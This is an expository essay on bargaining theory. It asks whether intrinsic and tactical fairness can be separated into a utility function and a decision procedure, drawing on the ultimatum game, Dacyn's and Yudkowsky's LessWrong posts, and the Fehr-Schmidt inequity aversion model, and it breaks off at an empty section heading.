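# Fairness in bargaining: can it be divided between a utility function and a decision procedure?

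## Bargaining games, utility functions and decision procedures

Bargaining theory is the study of how two or more parties divide a gain that they can get only by agreeing. A buyer and a seller both gain from a sale, but the buyer wants a low price and the seller a high one. Unions and employers face the same problem over wages. The modern theory began with Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which stated the problem mathematically.

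People sometimes refuse deals that would leave them better off than no deal. They may dislike the unequal split itself (intrinsic fairness) or want to discourage others from making them low offers (tactical fairness), and many people probably have both motives. Standard theory represents what an agent wants with a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes and of lotteries over outcomes, and treats the agent as maximising expected utility. It represents how the agent acts on those wants with a decision procedure, a rule that takes the agent's utilities, its beliefs and the game, and returns what the agent does. The question is whether intrinsic fairness belongs in the utility function and tactical fairness in the decision procedure.

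### Two games

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division of a fixed sum, say 100 units of money, and a responder accepts or refuses. Both players get the proposed shares if she accepts and nothing if she refuses. Guth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) pioneered laboratory work on the game in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*.

Suppose both players care only about their own money, and each knows this about the other. The game can then be solved by starting from the last move. A responder offered 1 unit accepts, because rejecting it would leave them with 0. The proposer foresees this, offers 1 and keeps 99. In experiments, however, many proposers offer a sizeable share and many responders reject small offers, according to the summary in *Testing game theory* (Weibull 2000).

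The demand game has no proposer. Both players name a share at the same time. If the two demands add up to 100 or less, each player gets what he or she named; otherwise both get nothing. The disagreement point is what the players get without an agreement, and in both games it is zero for each. (It would be higher for a seller with a second buyer waiting.) Some agreements waste money. For example, demands of 30 and 50 leave 20 units unclaimed. The Pareto frontier is the set of agreements from which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. In the demand game, it is all pairs of demands that add up to exactly 100.

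Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, define a Nash equilibrium as a combination of actions in which each player's action is best for her given what the others do. If Ann demands 70 of the 100 and Bob demands 30, neither can gain by changing only their own demand. A player who asks for less gets less, and a player who asks for more takes the total above 100 and gets nothing. The 70/30 division is therefore an equilibrium, and so is any other division of the 100.

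The same argument works for any other split of the money, including 50/50 and 60/40, so two people who disagree about which of those is fair can each point to an equilibrium. Even 100/0 is an equilibrium, though only just, because Bob gets nothing whatever he does. With demands in whole units, the game has 101 equilibria that use up the money, plus one in which both players demand all 100 and get nothing.

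What Ann should demand depends on what she expects Bob to demand. Suppose she thinks he will demand either 40 or 50. If she demands 50, she gets 50 for certain. If she demands 60, she gets 60 when Bob demands 40 and nothing when he demands 50, so demanding 60 is better on average only if she thinks the chance of his demanding 50 is below one in six. To choose a demand, each player therefore needs a belief about the other as well as a desire for money.

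Theorists have tried to reduce the number of equilibria by disturbing the game slightly and then shrinking the disturbance to zero. According to *Nash's demand game and resource-allocation*, which studies the division of concrete resources, some kinds of disturbance leave only the division that Nash's theory selects, while others, including several economically plausible ones, leave every division on the frontier except the endpoints. At least in those cases, something beyond self-interest has to select a division, and a shared idea of fairness is one candidate.

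### What a utility number means

Nash builds his theory on expected utility. He assumes that a person can compare any two prospects and that her preferences are transitive, so that if she prefers A to B and B to C she prefers A to C. He also assumes that in such a case some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B, and that she does not mind if someone swaps one prospect inside a lottery for another she likes equally well. From these assumptions follows the existence of a function u that ranks prospects as she does, and for which a lottery giving A with probability p and B otherwise has the value

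u(pA + (1 − p)B) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B).

The formula also gives a way to measure utility. We assign a responder the value 0 for getting nothing and 1 for getting all 100 units, then ask what certain sum she likes exactly as much as a coin toss between the two. If she answers 40, then u(40) = 0.5. The values 0 and 1 are arbitrary. If we use 20 and 70 instead, u(40) is 45 and her preferences are unchanged. In general, if u represents a person's preferences, so does au + b for any b and any positive a. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, since they have different zeros and degree sizes but rank temperatures in the same order.

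This freedom matters for fairness because it leaves "equal utility" without a definite meaning. If Ann and Bob are dividing 100 units of money and each person's utility equals the amount they get, equal utility means a 50/50 split. Multiplying Bob's utilities by three doesn't change his preferences, but equal utility now requires Ann's share to be three times Bob's, so Ann gets 75 and Bob gets 25.

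Nash's own solution avoids the problem. He proves that the only rule that meets his conditions for a reasonable bargain is to maximise the product of the two players' gains over the disagreement point. Tripling one player's gains does not change which bargain maximises that product. Under rules that equalise gains, however, rescaling one player's utilities can change the division. *Learning Bargaining Conventions* (Vanderschraaf 2018) gives the example of Richard Braithwaite and Howard Raiffa, who both looked for an equal-gains solution to the same sharing problem but arrived at different divisions because they scaled the payoffs differently. Saying that two people gained equally requires a way of comparing utilities between persons, which expected utility theory does not supply.

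### Three meanings of "utility" and one refused offer

Weibull strips the ultimatum game down to a single choice for each player. The proposer offers either 50/50 or 90/10, and the responder can refuse only the 90/10. Early experimentalists predicted that the proposer would offer 10 and the responder would take it. Weibull counts five assumptions behind that prediction:

1. the responder prefers taking the 10 to refusing it;
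2. she acts on her preferences;
3. the proposer knows, or thinks it likely enough, that both of these hold;
4. he prefers keeping 90 to keeping 50;
5. he acts on his knowledge and preferences.

When a responder refuses the 10, either she did not prefer to take it, which is a fact about her utility function, or she preferred to take it but refused anyway, which is a fact about her decision procedure. The answer depends partly on what "utility" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

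Some use "utility function" as a summary of choices, meaning whatever function the agent's choices maximise. If an agent refuses an unfair offer, then refusing had the higher utility for her. Her fairness is therefore part of her utility function by definition, whatever she does. The lecture notes *Utility* make the general point that no pattern of behaviour can by itself violate expected utility maximisation, since one can always suppose that the agent has a basic desire to behave in just that way.

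Others, including many economists in their daily practice, use "utility" to mean the material payoff, the money or goods a player receives, leaving aside any concern for other people or for fairness. Ten is again better than nothing by definition. The player's utility function now contains no fairness, so her refusal must either come from her decision procedure or count as a mistake. This definition can treat a fault in someone's goals as a fault in her reasoning. *Utility* describes a person who gives up some of her own good to relieve the pain of others. If she has gone wrong by selfish standards, the fault is plausibly in her goals, but anyone who defines utility as her own welfare must say that she reasons badly about how to reach them.

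The remaining reading of utility is the all-things-considered ranking, which covers everything that moves the agent, from bodily cravings to moral commitments. On this reading, the refusal can come from either the utility function or the decision procedure. One responder ranks "nothing for either of us" above "90 for him and 10 for me". Another would rather have the 10, but follows a rule of refusing low offers because people who follow it get better offers. The two behave identically, but only the first has fairness in the utility function. The question of where fairness belongs is therefore open only on this reading, because the other two settle it by definition.

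Someone may object that a player's commitment to a rule is one of her motives, so it belongs in her all-things-considered ranking too. But if the ranking includes every commitment, it becomes a summary of her choices again. To avoid this, we need some evidence about her motives besides her refusal.

### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

The backward reasoning in the ultimatum game assumes a decision procedure in which the responder waits for the offer and then picks the best act. She can instead choose a policy before any offer arrives, meaning a rule that covers every possible offer, such as "accept 40 or more and refuse anything less". She picks the rule that would serve her best and then sticks to it.

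Suppose her utility is just her own money, with no term for fairness. If she chooses act by act, she will accept 1, and a proposer who predicts this will offer 1. If she has the policy, a proposer who predicts this will offer 40, since keeping 60 beats getting nothing. The policy loses her money when the proposer fails to anticipate it. Suppose a fraction q of proposers predict her choice correctly and the rest offer 10 regardless. The policy then earns her 40q on average, against q + 10(1 − q) for act-by-act choice. The policy earns her more when q exceeds 10/49, about one in five.

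An offer of 40 together with her rule of refusing less is a Nash equilibrium of the ultimatum game. Game theorists who want to exclude it add a condition called subgame perfection, which requires the players' strategies to form an equilibrium from every later point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches. Her rule fails this condition because, after an offer of 1, refusing is not the best choice for someone who wants money. Advocates of act-level choice and advocates of policy-level choice disagree about whether a rational agent has to satisfy it. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses a $10 version to teach "logical decision theories", which belong on the policy side. Roughly, under these theories, an agent should choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision rule everywhere at once, including in the minds of people who predict it.

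A policy does not make her fair, though. If proposers can predict her responses perfectly and care only about money, her most profitable policy is to refuse anything below 99. The proposer can also adopt a policy, such as never offering more than 20. If both players commit in advance, they are in effect naming their demands at the same time, which puts them back in the demand game with its 101 ways of sharing the money. So a threshold of 40 has to come from something other than the ability to commit. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* proposes responding to an unfair offer so that the proposer ends up worse off than under fair cooperation. Applying this rule requires first deciding what fair cooperation would have been.

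### Four tests of a clean separation

Call a division of an agent into utility function and decision procedure a clean separation if it passes four tests:

1. Independence: one part can change while the other stays fixed.
2. Stability: each part stays the same from game to game.
3. Recoverability: an observer can recover the split from the agent's behaviour, or from the mechanism that produces it.
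4. Neutrality: the decision procedure carries no view about who should get what.

The money-minded responder passes the test of independence, since she kept one utility function while her procedure changed from acts to policies. On the choice-summary reading she would fail, because her choices would change with her procedure, and so would the utility function that summarises them. Independence also guards against double counting. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a renter who counts one advantage of a flat three times, by listing its good location, the short commute and a later start to the morning separately. A theorist makes the same mistake by writing a dislike of low offers into the responder's utility function because refusing them earns her more in the long run, and then giving her a policy of refusing them for the same reason.

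It is harder to find a utility function that stays fixed across games. Weibull cites an experiment by Armin Falk and colleagues in which the rate of refusal depended on what else the proposer could have offered. On that evidence, more responders would accept 90/10 if the proposer's only alternative had been 100/0. Weibull also guesses that most people would take the 10 if there were no proposer and they were choosing between 10 for themselves with 90 for a passive stranger, and nothing for either. No single utility function over final sums of money can fit all these cases. Weibull therefore defines preferences over whole plays of the game, which include the path of moves as well as the final sums. This keeps the function fixed but builds much of the game into it.

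A person's preferences may also depend on the other bargainer. Weibull imagines two people, each of whom is generous if and only if the other is. A coin toss decides which of them divides the money, and the winner either splits it 50/50 or keeps 90 and leaves 10. Two pairs of preferences fit this description. Either both would split the money evenly, so each is sure to get 50, or both would keep 90, so each has an even chance of getting 90 or 10. An analyst therefore can't write down either person's utility function without already knowing the other's.

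A utility function and a decision procedure cannot be recovered from behaviour alone, because any behaviour fits some utility function. Outside evidence can help separate them. Players at a world chess championship want to win and can see the board, so when one of them blunders, it is reasonable to attribute the mistake to their decision procedure rather than their goals. For bargaining, Weibull suggests asking subjects to rank all the possible plays of the game, but he notes that subjects who expect to play one another afterwards may have a reason to lie. A responder, for example, benefits from appearing to hate low offers.

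Looking inside the agent may not settle the question either, because the agent may have no separate module for its values. One commenter in the online discussion *What are we assuming about utility functions?* makes a similar point about beliefs and choices: the theorems behind expected utility show only that a coherent agent acts as if it first worked out probabilities and then chose the best option. The agent need not have separate modules for the two jobs, and the commenter gives the example of the Kalman filter, an algorithm that estimates a changing quantity from noisy measurements.

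Whether a decision procedure is neutral about fairness can depend on why the agent follows it. One of Nash's conditions is that two players in symmetric positions get equal utilities (on scales that display the symmetry), and he explains it as equality of bargaining skill. On that reading, his rule involves no view about who deserves what. A bargainer who follows the same rule because she thinks like cases deserve like shares does have such a view in her procedure. The responder's threshold of 40 can also be read in two ways. It may be her estimate of the most that proposers will concede, which belongs with her beliefs. But if it is the least she thinks anyone ought to offer her, her procedure contains a view about fair shares, and once a theorist moves that view into her utility function, the procedure has no threshold left to apply.

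## The disputed joint project and the case against any principled line

In July 2018 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, published two posts under the name Dacyn, doubting that there is a principled way to divide an agent into a utility function and a decision procedure. In the earlier post, *Conceptual problems with utility functions*, Dacyn (2018) criticises research on idealised agents for assuming that to be an agent is to maximise the expected value of some utility function. Dacyn thinks this is wrong except in special cases, such as a world with only one agent, and presents the argument as a strong intuition that may be hard to convey.

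### Values that the payoffs leave out

The argument of the earlier post has five steps:

1. In games like the ultimatum game, many outcomes are Pareto-optimal, and "perfectly rational" players have no clear way to choose among them.
2. Real people do reach outcomes in such games, and they do it by using their ideas of fairness.
3. Fairness is one of their values, so their values settle what the game leaves open.
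4. A utility function is supposed to contain all of an agent's values already.
5. So either the money was never the players' real utility, or some of their values lie outside the utility function.

One commenter made the obvious reply, which is to put fairness into the utility function and solve the game again. Suppose Ann and Bob dislike low shares so much that each prefers no deal to anything under 30. This changes the game, but every division from 30/70 to 70/30 is still acceptable to both, so they still need a way to choose. If they again choose by fairness, the new payoffs also leave out something they value. Dacyn therefore doubts that a "true" ultimatum game exists, meaning one whose payoffs include everything the players care about.

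Dacyn makes the same point about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Yudkowsky once devised a far-fetched version meant to be the true prisoner's dilemma. Dacyn thinks that even there, symmetry and hope drew Yudkowsky towards cooperating, and that these again look like human values. One commenter disputed this reading of Yudkowsky. Another worried that the argument puts an endless stack of levels on top of any utility function. Dacyn answered that the stack is the solution, because agents have to do something when a game has several equilibria, and they manage it by caring about more than anyone has so far written into their utility function.

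Two of the steps are open to challenge. Step 1 holds for the demand game, or for responders who choose policies, but someone who defends act-by-act choice will reject it for the ultimatum game, because a responder who chooses that way accepts 1 unit. Step 3 moves quickly from "something outside the payoffs settles the matter" to "values settle it". If Ann and Bob both grew up where people split things evenly, each may demand 50 because they expect the other to, even if neither thinks it is right. Dacyn therefore has a good case that utilities alone are not enough, but a weaker case that the missing ingredient must be a value.

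### Two partners who each claim 60

In a second post, dated 21 July, Dacyn tries to explain the point with an example. Dacyn starts by granting that intrinsic and tactical fairness are different.

Suppose Ann and Bob have made 100 units of profit on a joint project. Each thinks they did more of the work, so each thinks it would be fair to get 60 and leave the other 40. They could split the difference and take 50 each, but this method rewards exaggeration. If Ann raises her claim to 70 while Bob stays at 60, the midpoint between her 70/30 and his 40/60 is 55/45, so she gains 5 by taking a more flattering view of her own work.

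Dacyn suggests that they randomise instead, so that each gets 40 on average and 20% of the time they fail to agree and get nothing. One way to do this is to carry out Ann's division 40% of the time, Bob's division 40% of the time, and no division in the remaining 20%. Ann's average is then 0.4 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 40, and so is Bob's. (An 80% chance of an even split would give the same averages.)

The general rule is simple. Let Ann claim a and Bob claim b, where a + b is more than 100. Bob thinks Ann should have 100 − b, and that is what she gets on average. In the same way, Bob gets 100 − a. Between them they average 200 − a − b, so if every deal they make shares out the full 100, talks must fail with probability

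(a + b − 100)/100.

They can produce these averages by carrying out Ann's division with probability (100 − b)/100 and Bob's with probability (100 − a)/100. If Bob's claim stays at 60, the results for different claims by Ann are:

| Ann's claim | Ann's average | Bob's average | Chance of no deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 60 | 0% |
| 60 | 40 | 40 | 20% |
| 70 | 40 | 30 | 30% |
| 100 | 40 | 0 | 60% |

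When Ann raises her claim from 60 to 70, she still gets 40, while Bob falls to 30. Dacyn calls this "meta-fairness" or "inexploitability", meaning that people with more biased ideas of fairness can't use the system to get more money. This property depends on both partners keeping to their claims. If Ann lowered her claim to 50 whenever she met someone claiming 60, Bob would get 50 instead of 40, and he would have a reason to claim 60 whatever he believed was fair.

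Ann and Bob lose a fifth of their profit this way, on average. A cleverer rule alone can't avoid the loss. Suppose neither of them can change their own average by misstating their claim. Ann's average then depends only on Bob's claim, and Bob's depends only on Ann's. If the two averages must also add up to 100 whatever the claims, neither can change, because a new claim from Ann could change only Bob's average, and the total would then no longer be 100. Only rules that ignore the claims, such as always splitting evenly, meet both conditions. Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, reports a broader result of this kind about utilities. Under a few assumptions, liars can in some situations exploit any bargaining system that always reaches a Pareto-optimal outcome.

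One suggestion is to give what would otherwise be wasted to a third person, Charlie, so that Ann and Bob take 40 each and Charlie gets the other 20. But Charlie then profits from their disagreement and has a reason to bribe Ann to raise her claim. The commenter who proposed the idea, in an online discussion five years before Dacyn's posts, noted this problem and also that the scheme fails if everyone who could take Charlie's role is already a party to the deal.

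### Yudkowsky's rule

That discussion followed Yudkowsky's 2013 post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, the source of the idea behind Dacyn's example. Yudkowsky considers agents that know each other's source code and can therefore predict each other's choices. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2014) constructs such agents for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. They can cooperate with one another and are "unexploitable", meaning that they never cooperate when the opponent defects. This definition does not involve fair shares. But bargainers can cooperate on many terms, some much better for one side than the other, so Yudkowsky has to define exploitation relative to a bargain that the agent already considers fair.

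His example is a prisoner's dilemma played for four rounds. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating throughout therefore gives each player 12, and defecting throughout gives each 8. Suppose one agent reads its opponent's code and finds that the opponent will cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, provided the agent cooperates in all four. The agent would get 9 and the opponent 14. Although 9 is better than 8, Yudkowsky thinks it obvious that a rational agent should refuse. If opponents can see that it would accept 9, they have no reason to let it have 12.

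Now suppose the opponent honestly believes that 12/12 is unfair to it and that 11/13 would be right. If the agent accepts 11/13, it gives others an incentive to shift their ideas of fairness in their own favour. Yudkowsky proposes that the agent can safely accept something worse for both, such as 10/11. The opponent then gets 11, less than the 12 it would have had by accepting the agent's idea of fairness, so it gains nothing by disagreeing. The opponent can accept the deal for the same reason, because the agent's 10 is less than the 11 the opponent considered fair. Both still do better than 8. As informal advice to negotiators, the rule is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have at the point you think fair.

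In practice, each side could prepare a list of fallback deals, starting with the one it thinks fair. Yudkowsky's illustration goes from 100/100 to 98/99 to 96/98, with no agreement as the last resort. Each step lowers the other side's payoff, even if it lowers the agent's more. The two lists should overlap unless one side has a completely skewed idea of fairness. The agent must not adjust its list in ways that reward skewed claims, and it must take account of the other side's alternatives. When a buyer insists on an unfairly low price for paperclips, the seller might let him have only half as many at that price, but this does not penalize him if he can buy the other half next door on the same terms.

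Yudkowsky does not explain where the fair point comes from. Utilities have no common scale, so he assumes a "magical" solution, N, and asks how agents should use it. He hopes that a good account of how to use N might help theorists work out what N is.

### Whether to add a penalty

Dacyn's 40/40 does not quite follow Yudkowsky's rule. Ann thinks Bob should get 40, and he does, so he is no worse off than at the point she considers fair. The example fits a variant from the comments on Yudkowsky's 2013 post, in which each side gets exactly what the other side thinks fair for it. Other commenters call this "Stuart's solution", and one uses the initials SA, so it is almost certainly Stuart Armstrong's. Yudkowsky later wrote that an earlier impossibility proof of Armstrong's had prompted his own proposal.

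In the four-round game, the variant gives the agent the 11 that its opponent would allow it, and the opponent the 12 that the agent would allow. Both do better than under Yudkowsky's 10/11. The variant's weakness is that an agent loses nothing by overclaiming. If Ann raises her claim to 100, she still gets 40 and Bob gets nothing. One commenter describes "pirates", agents who maximize their own payoff and break ties by choosing the outcome that is worst for the other side. A pirate in Ann's position would claim everything, though even a small penalty for overclaiming would stop it. Even without spite, Ann could threaten to claim 100 unless Bob lowers his claim, and carrying out the threat wouldn't lower her payoff.

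*Cooperative Oracles* (2017), a formal treatment of Yudkowsky's idea, gives an example of such a penalty. Two players each think that they should get 1.1 and the other 0.8. Under Armstrong's variant both would get 0.8. Here, however, each insists that for every unit by which they fall short of 1.1, the other must fall 0.1 units below 0.8. If both end up with the same amount u, then

u = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u),

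which makes u about 0.77. The penalty costs each of them about 0.03. In return, each would now do strictly better by accepting the other's terms, which would bring them the full 0.8.

If both sides are honest, this loss serves no purpose, so several commenters wanted the penalty to be as small as possible. One let both agents choose how steeply their fallback deals should decline and concluded that the best choices bring them as close as they like to Armstrong's outcome. Yudkowsky replied by considering a population of bargainers in which most hold out for N but a few will accept something worse. If overclaiming carries no penalty, everyone has a reason to overclaim in the hope of meeting one of the few, and two overclaimers who meet destroy a great deal of value. On this argument, the penalty can be close to zero among agents who read each other perfectly and never give in, but it has to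 be larger if some agents will give in.

### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

Dacyn's arrangement needs a joint lottery in which Ann's division sometimes wins. She has no such chance as the responder in an ultimatum game with Bob. But she can decide at random. Suppose she thinks 60 is her fair share, and Bob offers her 40 and keeps 60 for himself. If she accepts with probability p, he gets 60p on average. She thinks he deserves 40, so she wants 60p to be no more than 40, which means that p can be at most 2/3. More generally, if she thinks her fair share is f and he offers her a smaller amount x, she should accept with a probability of at most

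(100 − f)/(100 − x).

If Ann accepts the low offer with probability exactly 2/3, Bob averages 40, the same as he would have got by offering her 60. If she accepts slightly less often, the low offer is strictly worse for him than offering 60. But this deterrent leaves Ann with an average of only about 27, and a third of the deals fail, compared with a fifth under the joint lottery.

A commenter on the 2013 post came close to this rule. If no agreement means 8 each, an agent who thinks 12/12 is fair can accept an offer of 11/13 with 80% probability. The opponent then averages 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as it would get by agreeing to 12/12. Yudkowsky adds a small extra penalty in his $10 version of the ultimatum game. A responder who thinks $5 is fair accepts $4 about 83% of the time, so the proposer averages $4.98.

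A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a post about Yudkowsky's rule, points out that Ann could also deter low offers by refusing everything below 60. Accepting low offers at random is better for her when Bob is not trying to cheat her. If he sincerely thinks 40 is her fair share and will not offer more, they never make a deal under the strict threshold, but they reach one in two out of three cases under the random rule.

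The same post describes a real attempt to bargain this way. Its author told their boss that they would certainly stay in the job after the top performance rating, but with a probability of only 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% if put on a performance improvement plan. The rating was average, and the author rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. The boss did not see the roll and had to take the author's word for it. The other side also has to learn the schedule before settling on an offer. One commenter imagines a proposer who fixed a low offer before hearing anything about the responder's policy. The responder must then decide whether to keep rolling dice for the sake of her dealings with other proposers or just take the money.

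Ann may also need to accept less often than the formula allows, because Bob may not know what kind of responder he is facing. Suppose most responders in the $10 game accept an offer of $3 with probability 70%. A proposer who keeps $7 then averages $4.90, slightly less than the $5 from an even split. But if a few are "doves" who accept with probability 90%, he averages $6.30 from them. Yudkowsky calculates that the low offer earns more than an even split once more than 1 responder in 14 is a dove. The other responders would then have to refuse more often to keep it from being profitable.

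The formula does not limit Ann's claim to 60. As with a fixed threshold, a higher claim gets her more from a proposer who cares only about money and can predict her. But if she claims 80 and Bob still offers 40, she accepts only a third of the time, and her average drops to about 13. Proposers can also randomize whether they meet a high demand. Yudkowsky suggests that a proposer who thinks $5 is fair should answer a demand for $9 by offering $9 with a probability of at most 55%, so that the responder averages less than $5.

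### Whether the example removes the line

Dacyn sees two notions of fairness in Ann's way of bargaining. Her object-level fairness makes her think 60/40 is the right division. Her resistance to exploitation makes her prefer 40/40 to 40/60, even though she gets 40 either way and Bob loses 20. Dacyn agrees that these notions are different but thinks they are less different than they appear. Dacyn is also not sure there is a principled way to separate the whole process into a "utility function" and a "decision theory" (Dacyn's term for the decision procedure). The second post offers little argument for this beyond the example.

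The example gives some support to the claim that the two notions of fairness are similar, because either one could lead Ann to prefer 40/40 to 40/60. She might prefer it because it discourages inflated claims, or because she thinks she did more of the work than Bob and 40/40 is closer to the division she believes is fair.

Even so, Ann's claim and her rule of response pass the test of independence. She can keep her claim at 60 and switch from accepting at random to a strict threshold, or keep the random rule and raise her claim to 70. But the claim is hard to fit into a scheme with only two parts. If Ann's utility is just her money, her utility function doesn't contain the number 60, yet her decision procedure needs that number to determine how often she accepts. *Cooperative Oracles* deals with this by giving each player both a utility function and a "fair set", the outcomes in which that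 player does not feel exploited, which may include outcomes where the player exploits others. So the formal version has a utility function, a fair set and a bargaining procedure, and anyone who wants only two parts has to decide where to put the fair set.

Some of it may belong with Ann's beliefs. She and Bob may agree that profit should be divided according to effort and disagree only about who worked harder. A reliable record of their hours could then end the dispute without changing what either of them values. But the principle itself is not a belief about what happened on the project. If Ann's procedure uses that principle to work out her claim, the procedure fails the test of neutrality.

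The gap that Dacyn's earlier post complained of can also reappear inside the bargaining procedure. If Ann claims only 40 and Bob only 50, every division from 40/60 to 50/50 gives both of them at least what they think fair, and they still have to choose one. *Cooperative Oracles* proves that, if the fair sets meet a continuity condition, some outcome is acceptable to all the players and cannot be improved for one without hurting another or leaving the acceptable set. It does not prove that this outcome is unique, and where there are several, the procedure picks one arbitrarily.

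Dacyn also argues that even if someone found a clean separation, resistance to exploitation might be no simpler an idea than fairness, and that the utility-function framework wrongly equates resisting exploitation with maximisation. The example supports the point about maximisation, at least for an agent who compares only the outcomes in front of her. If Ann simply wants as much money as possible, she has no reason to prefer 40/40 to 40/60 unless she also considers what Bob would have claimed with a different idea of fairness, and how much money (not utility) he would have taken.

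## The view that fairness belongs in the utility function

Defenders of the standard framework reply to Dacyn that a utility function is wrong if it leaves out something the player cares about. If the player cares about equal shares, decent treatment or reward for work, those go into the utilities. The decision procedure then only has to form beliefs about the other players and pick the best response to them.

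Expected utility theory allows a player's utility function to include fairness. Werner Güth, who helped to invent the ultimatum game experiment, has said that the game shows game theory to be wrong, but the game theorist Eric van Damme disagrees in his section of *How Werner Güth’s ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior* (van Damme, Binmore and colleagues 2014). The axioms of expected utility concern a player's preferences over outcomes, and an outcome is the whole division, including what the other player gets. Nothing in the axioms requires selfishness. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, added that assumption so that they could concentrate on games, supposing that everybody in the economy wants money. Many people have equated payoffs with money ever since. A responder who refuses 10 units therefore casts doubt on the claim that she wants only money,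 but she may still be reasoning well about how to get what she wants.

On this view, tactical fairness needs no special treatment. A selfish proposer offers 40 because he wants money and fears that the responder will refuse a lower offer. A selfish responder can also have a tactical reason to refuse if she will bargain again. Suppose refusing 10 today might raise tomorrow's offer from 10 to 40. She gives up 10 for a chance to gain 30, which is worth it if the chance is better than one in three. She has no such reason in a single game with a stranger, so if she refuses there and has not made a mistake, defenders of this view attribute the refusal to her utilities.

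### A dislike of unequal shares

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, give the view a definite formula. They assume that some people are selfish and others dislike inequality between themselves and the people they are playing with. If player i receives x_i and the other player receives x_j, player i's utility is

U_i = x_i − α_i·max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β_i·max(x_i − x_j, 0).

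The first term is the player's own money. The number α measures how much the player minds being behind, and β how much he or she minds being ahead. At most one of the two penalties applies at a time. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β is never larger than α. They also keep β between 0 and 1, because someone with a β of 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce a lead by a dollar. (They believe that some people enjoy being ahead, but find that such people make almost no difference to the results they study.)

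Now suppose a proposer offers a responder a share s of the total, where s is less than a half. She would get s and he would get 1 − s, leaving her 1 − 2s behind. Accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s) to her. Refusing is worth 0, since both then get nothing and there is no inequality. She accepts if

s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, or s ≥ α/(1 + 2α).

At exactly this share she is indifferent, and we can suppose that she accepts. The lowest share she will take depends on α as follows:

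| α | Lowest acceptable share | Out of 100 units | Proposer's loss per unit she gives up by refusing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/4 | 25 | 3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | about 33 | 2 |
| 4 | 4/9 | about 44 | 1.25 |

The threshold approaches a half as α grows but never reaches it. She also accepts any offer above a half, because with β below 1 the discomfort of being ahead never outweighs the money.

When the proposer gives the responder one unit, he loses one unit and narrows the gap between them by two. The transfer is worth it to him if 2β is more than 1, so he offers half if β is above 0.5. If β is below 0.5, he would rather keep the money and offers some only because she can refuse. If he knows her α, he then offers exactly α/(1 + 2α).

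### Fair offers from selfish proposers

Usually he does not know her α and has to guess. Fehr and Schmidt suggest a population in which 30% of responders have an α of 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1 and 10% have 4. A proposer who cares only about money and believes these figures can work out what each offer would earn him from 100 units:

| Offer | Responders who accept | His average |
|---|---|---|
| just above 0 | 30% | about 30 |
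| 25 | 60% | 45 |
| about 33 | 90% | 60 |
| about 44 | 100% | about 56 |

The proposer's best offer is a third of the money, although his utility function contains no fairness. The separation between utility function and decision procedure works well here, because the responders' dislike of inequality is in their utility functions and the proposer's generosity comes from his beliefs about them.

His own dislike of being ahead and his fear of refusal can also reinforce each other. Suppose his dislike is mild, with a β of 0.3. If the responder couldn't refuse, he would give her nothing. If she could refuse but he cared only about money, he would offer her 33. With both motives he offers 44, because giving up money for extra safety now lowers his utility by less. He switches from 33 to 44 at a β of about 0.235. So we can't divide his offer of 44 into a fair part and a tactical part by adding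 up what each motive would have produced alone. The agent himself may still have two separate parts.

Researchers can try to measure proposers' preferences and beliefs separately. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, asked proposers in a large representative Dutch sample how likely they thought various responses were. They combined these probabilities with people's choices in the ultimatum game to estimate how much people disliked inequality. Without the probabilities, an analyst would have to make assumptions about a proposer's beliefs to infer his preferences from a generous offer.

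The model's main attraction is that the same utilities can produce very different behaviour in different games. Fehr and Schmidt consider a market in which several proposers compete to sell something to one buyer, who can take only the best offer. In equilibrium the buyer gets the entire gain, however much the sellers dislike inequality. A seller who is outbid gets nothing and still ends up behind the buyer, so he can't make the outcome equal by holding back and may as well try to win. Alvin Roth and colleagues ran this game in four countries with nine proposers, and play reached the predicted outcome after about five or six rounds. In an ultimatum game, the responder can always bring about equality by refusing.

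This is limited evidence of the stability that a clean separation needs. Fehr and Schmidt chose the percentages above to match ultimatum game results, so we learn little from the match. The market result holds for any α and β, so we can't use it to check whether a particular person has the same α from one game to the next. Fehr and Schmidt call their comparison across games rather crude and propose a stricter test in which each person's α and β are estimated in one game and used to predict what that person does in another.

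Bolton and Ockenfels (2000), in *ERC*, also build a model in which people care about their own money and about how they stand relative to others. The main difference from Fehr and Schmidt's model is that each player compares herself with the group average rather than with every other player. Fehr and Schmidt argue that this causes trouble in larger groups. If all but one member of a group contribute to a common project, each contributor is below the average, but punishing another contributor would close the gap just as well as punishing the freeloader. The models also differ for two players. Bolton and Ockenfels assume that the marginal discomfort from inequality is zero at an equal split, so a proposer who always wants more money will keep slightly more than half if nobody can stop him.

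A positive α or β means that a person dislikes unequal shares, but Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that their model does not explain why. A responder may dislike inequality itself, or she may take a low offer as a sign of bad intentions and want to punish the proposer. The difference matters if her refusals depend on what else the proposer could have offered, because the model cannot allow for this, as Dean (2017) points out in *Social Preferences*.

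### The joint project with a 60% share

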